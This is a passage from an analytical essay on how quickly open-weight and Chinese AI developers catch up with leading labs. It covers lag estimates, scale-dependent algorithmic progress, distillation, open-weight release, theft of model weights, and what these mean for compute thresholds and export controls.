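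On the slower estimates of g, the open-weight developers would have to spend nearly as much on training as the leaders do, which is hard to believe. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, although investors have since valued the company at $65 billion and it could spend their money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7. If training budgets differ by the same factor, the formula predicts a lag of about 17 months at g = 3.92, 11 months at 8.4 and 5 months at 84. Only the last of these is within the measured range of 4 to 8 months.

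National shares don't reliably show how much compute any one company used for a training run, since companies use most chips for other work and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. But Epoch's estimates for individual models suggest the same conclusion. Training GPT-5 took 11 times as many operations as training Kimi K2.5, while at g = 8.4 the formula gives a spending ratio of at most about 3 for a lag of under six months.

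Followers are therefore catching up through more than a general fall in training costs. They may learn from published methods, train on the leaders' outputs, or improve an existing model instead of starting again. Z.ai says it took the last route with GLM-5.3. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and put more computing power into the later stages of training. In Z.ai's own tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24% to 54% in two months. Anthropic's tests also found a large improvement.

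### Whether the lag is growing

If followers had kept their budgets flat while leaders raised theirs 3.57-fold a year, the lag would have grown by about 0.93 years each year. Over the roughly 1.8 years between the midpoints of Epoch's two general measurements, that would have added about 20 months, but the lag grew by one month. Followers have clearly not kept their budgets flat, though other factors may also have helped them.

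Hacking tests suggest the lag is shrinking. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the models it tested in 2026. CAISI's overall estimate fell from about 8 months for V4 Pro to about 6 for GLM-5.2, which came out two months later. Barry's October figure of 6 to 7 months is higher than some of these, but he used a different index. SemiAnalysis also sees a change in usefulness. In August its analysts judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its money, but said nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work.

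A jump at the frontier can widen the gap at any time. The highest score in Epoch's May data was 159, for GPT-5.5 Pro, and by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. That is a gain of 15 points in about seven months, compared with a usual pace of 14 points a year, and followers have to make the same jump to keep the lag from growing. AISI warned in July that its figures couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test. The lag has probably moved up and down between about four and eight months, with no trend reliable enough to extend to 2028.

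### How long a rule on leading developers covers a new capability

A government that regulates only the leading developers can expect to cover a new capability for roughly four to eight months after its public release. After that, an open-weight model probably has the capability, and anyone who can rent a few chips can use it without the leader's safeguards. The third wait, until others can train such a model themselves, may last years, but it gives no protection once they can download one.

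If the government learns of the capability before release, the period of cover also includes the weeks or months the company keeps the model to itself. Leaders also extend the period by delaying a release for safety reasons, provided every company with the same capability does so too.

AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders. Defenders who are ready after 15 months, as in the earlier example, finish seven months late if the lag is eight months and eleven months late if it is four. Even if the leader recognised the ability on the first day, defenders would need a year to respond, which is longer than either lag. Fixing a software flaw can take much less than a year, but defenders still have little time to spare. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users,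 at roughly $1,000 each.

A threshold based on training compute may not cover a follower when it catches up. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about half the European threshold of 10^25. All three scored at least 18 points higher than GPT-4, which was above the threshold. GLM-5.3 would be even harder to cover with a rule based on large new training runs, because Z.ai made it without training a new base model.

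## Which efficiency gains reach other developers

Open-weight developers have stayed closer to the leaders than the lag formula usually predicts for such small training budgets. The formula leaves out both copying and the improvements that leaders keep private. Private improvements strengthen the performance effect because only the leaders get more from their spending. Copying helps the followers and widens access, even in a year when training gets no cheaper.

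### What the leaders keep to themselves

OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues see this as a sign that leading developers have become reluctant to share methods their profits depend on. New methods still spread, but mostly through leaks, staff who change employers, and researchers elsewhere who have the same idea.

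The lag formula shows roughly what secrecy is worth. Suppose that effective compute per dollar grows g-fold a year, that algorithms contribute a-fold of this, and that every new algorithm stays secret for d years. A follower then trains with algorithms that are d years old, which lengthens its wait by

extra lag = d × ln(a) / ln(g)

If a is 2.8 and g is 3.92, the extra lag is about three quarters of d, so each month of secrecy adds about three weeks to the lag. Nobody outside the companies knows the average value of d.

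Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Some sell access to these chips through cloud services, but Pilz and colleagues think the companies' own teams probably pay less and get new chips sooner. By the same formula, a company that paid a third less per operation would gain about three and a half months on a rival with an equal budget.

The leaders can also pay for more researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders' researchers also have more chips, and experiments use most of the compute that AI companies buy. Epoch AI doubts that followers innovate faster, and the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. A shortage of chips does give followers a reason to try risky, efficient designs,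 since they lose less from a failed run than a leader does. But when followers publish what they find, the leaders use it as well.

### Improvements that pay more on larger runs

A follower with a small compute budget may know about an improvement and still gain little from it, because some improvements save a larger share of the compute on large training runs than on small ones. Researchers call these improvements *scale-dependent*. The usual estimates of algorithmic progress ignore this effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes in its main calculation that better algorithms give the same gain at every compute budget, but notes that the gain could grow substantially with the budget.

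The scaling law shows how this could happen. A model's loss above the floor falls as C^(−α), where C is the compute used. If a new method raises the exponent from α to β, the old method needs f times as much compute to match it, and

f = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If the exponent rose from 0.10 to 0.15, for instance, f would grow as the cube root of C, and the method would be worth ten times as much on a run a thousand times larger.

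Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven well-known innovations into those that depend on compute and those that don't. They used published results to estimate each innovation's gain, which is how many times more compute the older method would need. They then tested five of the seven on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

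| Innovation | Published gain | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute-dependent** | | | |
| Transformer (reads all the words at once) | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the model for each word) | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some earlier ones) | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
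| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| **Compute-independent** | | | |
| Rotary embeddings (a better way to mark word order) | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps the model's internal numbers in a steady range) | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (makes better use of a chip's fast memory) | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The two compute-dependent innovations tested did better on the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, but neither helped even there. The largest gains in the compute-dependent group come from the transformer and mixture of experts, which they did not test. The three compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of 3.5 on the smaller model and only 1.8 on the larger one, so some improvements may favour small developers. Two model sizes are too few to confirm either pattern.

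Henry Josephson, a co-author of the study, concluded that the most valuable advances need a lot of compute to find and check. A commenter on his summary objected that multi-query attention is meant to make a model cheaper to run, which the tests did not measure. The commenter also said that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in experiments of about 10^19 operations, or an hour on one H100 chip. Barnett's estimate for the transformer is of the same order. An improvement can therefore take little compute to discover and still mainly benefit developers with large budgets.

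The stronger evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which set out to explain an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. On very small models, all the innovations tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the innovations' benefits partly overlap.

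They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design that it replaced, which reads text one word at a time. To reach an easy target the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they put the total gain from algorithms at 3,360-fold:

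- 352-fold from the change to the transformer;
- 3.7-fold from a better division of compute between model size and training data;
- 2.6-fold from everything that helps all sizes equally.

The scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the better division of compute, make up 88% of the total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. That total is about half the 6,930-fold gain that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites from the same work, though the scale-independent part is the same in both. For a run of only 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have brought a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that better hardware brings in a decade.

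They trained tiny models, so they had to extrapolate a long way. They also admit that few researchers have tuned LSTMs carefully at scale, so the transformer's advantage may be smaller than it looks. They did not test better training data themselves, and it might account for some of the missing gain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had looked for changes in the scaling exponent and found them negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the changes to transformers since 2017 that they tested barely affect the exponent. The disagreement is over the transformer itself, which every serious developer already uses.

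The budgets in their finding are also small, which limits how far it applies to followers. At 10^17 operations per dollar, a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations costs $130,000 and a run of 10^16 costs ten cents. Scale-dependent progress up to 2023 therefore left hobbyists behind, but a company with a few million dollars could get most of it. Such progress will not widen the leaders' advantage over that company unless newer methods depend on scale as the transformer does. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might depend on scale this way, but they did not study it.

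If newer methods do depend on scale, they help the leading developers much as faster budget growth would. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* treats the two effects as mathematically equivalent.

### When AI systems do the research

A leader's best model may itself become a source of private gains if it can help design chips and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in a footnote in 2023. By 2026 the companies were publishing figures about it, all self-reported. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled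 researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. Nor does either measure how much of the gain stays private, because a follower can pay to use many of the same models. The leaders have a private advantage only if they keep their best model to themselves for a while or can afford to run far more copies of it. In April, Epoch AI judged the effect noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years and perhaps widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

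Chips may matter more once AI systems do most of the research, because the same chips would have to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. The commenter on Josephson's summary guessed that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic research by a factor of about 2 with human researchers and about 3.5 with automated ones. These guesses come from a simple formula, but they suggest that a follower short of chips would fall behind faster once research is automated.

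*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a limit on how far a leader could get this way. In its extreme case of scale-dependent progress, better algorithms make a model more capable only while the developer has enough training compute to use them. A leader whose AI systems invented a much better algorithm would have to wait for more chips to get the full benefit, and a follower with a tenth of the chips would get much less from the same algorithm.

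### How methods and skills reach the followers

Other developers can often reconstruct a method once they know it works. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute.

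Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought this had become the main way efficiency gains left the leading companies. Epoch AI notes that people move from richer institutions to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but also the other way. It doubts that copied methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working.

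Followers can also buy some of what the leaders use. Much of today's training happens in *environments*, simulated workspaces where a model practises a task and receives a score. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and that followers buy them later at a steep discount. This is also an access effect, but it comes from cheaper data, so no measure of compute would show it.

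A customer can also pay to use the leader's model instead of training one. This gives small companies access to models they could never have trained themselves, and many of the people that falling training costs are supposed to help already get their AI this way. The provider still sets the terms of use. Some providers let customers train a version of the model further, but it stays on the provider's computers.

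### What distillation transfers

In its original, stricter form, distillation trained a weaker model on the probabilities that a stronger one gave to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough for that, so distillation now amounts to training on the stronger model's answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from February 2026, calls it a shortcut to more compute, because the weaker model's developer buys answers that its own chips would otherwise have to generate. Leading developers also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

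Epoch AI gives scores for DeepSeek's R1 and for several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models that were trained on R1's answers. Size here means the number of parameters a model uses for each word.

| Model | Size | Contest mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
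| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even a distilled model a fifth of R1's size kept almost all of R1's ability in easier mathematics, but it kept less of R1's ability in contest mathematics and science. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and they can perform better on tests than in ordinary use. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

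Reinforcement learning also limits what a follower can gain from distillation, because a model needs to learn from its own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Distillation can give the follower's model a good start, but the follower then has to do the reinforcement learning on its own chips.

### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms of service by using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. It reported more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helps to build the open model Olmo, thought DeepSeek's total was too small to matter much. He estimated that the other two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve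 a model meaningfully, since a comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But he said that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse, and he did not think distillation was crucial to these companies' progress.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, shows how common the practice has become. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to further train an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as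 just one factor, along with progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Independent writers mostly side with the second view. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that examples from a strong model are a very good way to start training a reasoning model, but argues that Chinese progress would not slow substantially without them. Epoch AI gives distillation more credit. It estimates, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, which narrows a tenfold compute gap but does not close it.

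A saving of that size would be enough to explain the measured lag of 4 to 8 months. If Chinese companies train with a seventh of the American companies' budgets, the lag formula gives about 17 months at g = 3.92. A threefold saving from distillation would cut this to about 7 months. At g = 8.4, the lag would fall from 11 months to 5. Copied methods that saved as much compute would fit equally well, so this doesn't prove that distillation was the cause. Nobody has published a comparison of the same developer's progress with and without distillation, and both governments and companies have reasons to prefer one answer.

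### Why nobody can take back published parameters

All these routes leave the follower with some training to do, but publishing a model's parameters removes that step. With constant budgets, the lag formula puts a hobbyist with $1,000 about ten years behind a leader with $1 billion. If the leader publishes its model, the hobbyist can have the same capability as soon as the download finishes. This doesn't require a larger budget, because renting chips to run the model costs a tiny fraction of what training it did.

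Publishing a model also gives other developers a better starting point. They can train it further, as Z.ai did with its own earlier model to make GLM-5.3, or use it as a teacher. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects open-weight models to become more common as teachers because the best ones are now very strong and easy to modify. A company could not prevent this by ending sales of access to its closed model.

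Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people hold copies on computers unknown to the developer, and no later version or policy change affects those copies. Pilz and colleagues call this "irreversible proliferation". They also recognise that open weights let independent researchers examine a model closely, and they cite a proposal to give selected researchers that kind of access without publishing the weights.

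Whether people get capabilities through open models depends on company strategy, which changes often. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first. Alibaba also showed signs of moving towards closed models, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek published R1.

Someone who steals a model's parameters can use them as if they had been published. Pilz and colleagues expect rival companies, states and perhaps large terrorist groups to try to steal the parameters of highly capable models. For a thief with few chips, a stolen model is more useful than a stolen training method, because it requires only enough chips to run.

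### What limits on a follower's chips can't stop

| Route | What the follower gets | Chips the follower needs | What the leader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods and staff moves | Knowledge of how to train | Enough for a full training run | Publish less |
| Paid access | Use of the model | None | Refuse customers or requests |
| Distillation | Selected skills | Enough to train the weaker model | Limit who can use its best models |
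| Open-weight release | The whole model | Enough to run it | Decide before publishing |
| Theft | The whole model | Enough to run it | Improve security |

A chip limit has its full effect on a follower who learns only the method, because that follower still has to train the model. It has much less effect on a follower who distills the leader's model, and almost none on one who gets a published or stolen model, unless that follower wants to run a great many copies. For distilled, published or stolen models, how fast a capability spreads depends mainly on the leader's decisions about release, customers and security.

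This gives a government that worries about diffusion a reason to regulate the leading developers. Suppose export limits delay a rival's own training by a year, but a leading developer publishes an equally capable model after three months. The rival then has the capability nine months earlier than the export limits would have allowed. A rule that required leading developers to test models before publishing them, and to protect them from theft, would address that directly, and it would apply to a handful of companies that the government can already identify.

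But followers with large budgets would still advance. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large technology firms, which have plenty of their own data. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from followers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. An American rule on publication would not bind these companies, and all less advanced developers can use the models they publish.

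For these companies, chips remain the scarcer resource. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, and that those two spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. Lambert thinks that stopping distillation completely is nearly impossible and that restricting chip sales would do far more. Followers that have to rely on their own research need more chips, so a government could make its chip limits more effective by tightening how leading developers release and secure their models. On the earlier figures, ending distillation might lengthen the wait from about 7 months to at most about 17. It would reach 17 only if distillation saves followers as much as threefold and they found no substitute for it.
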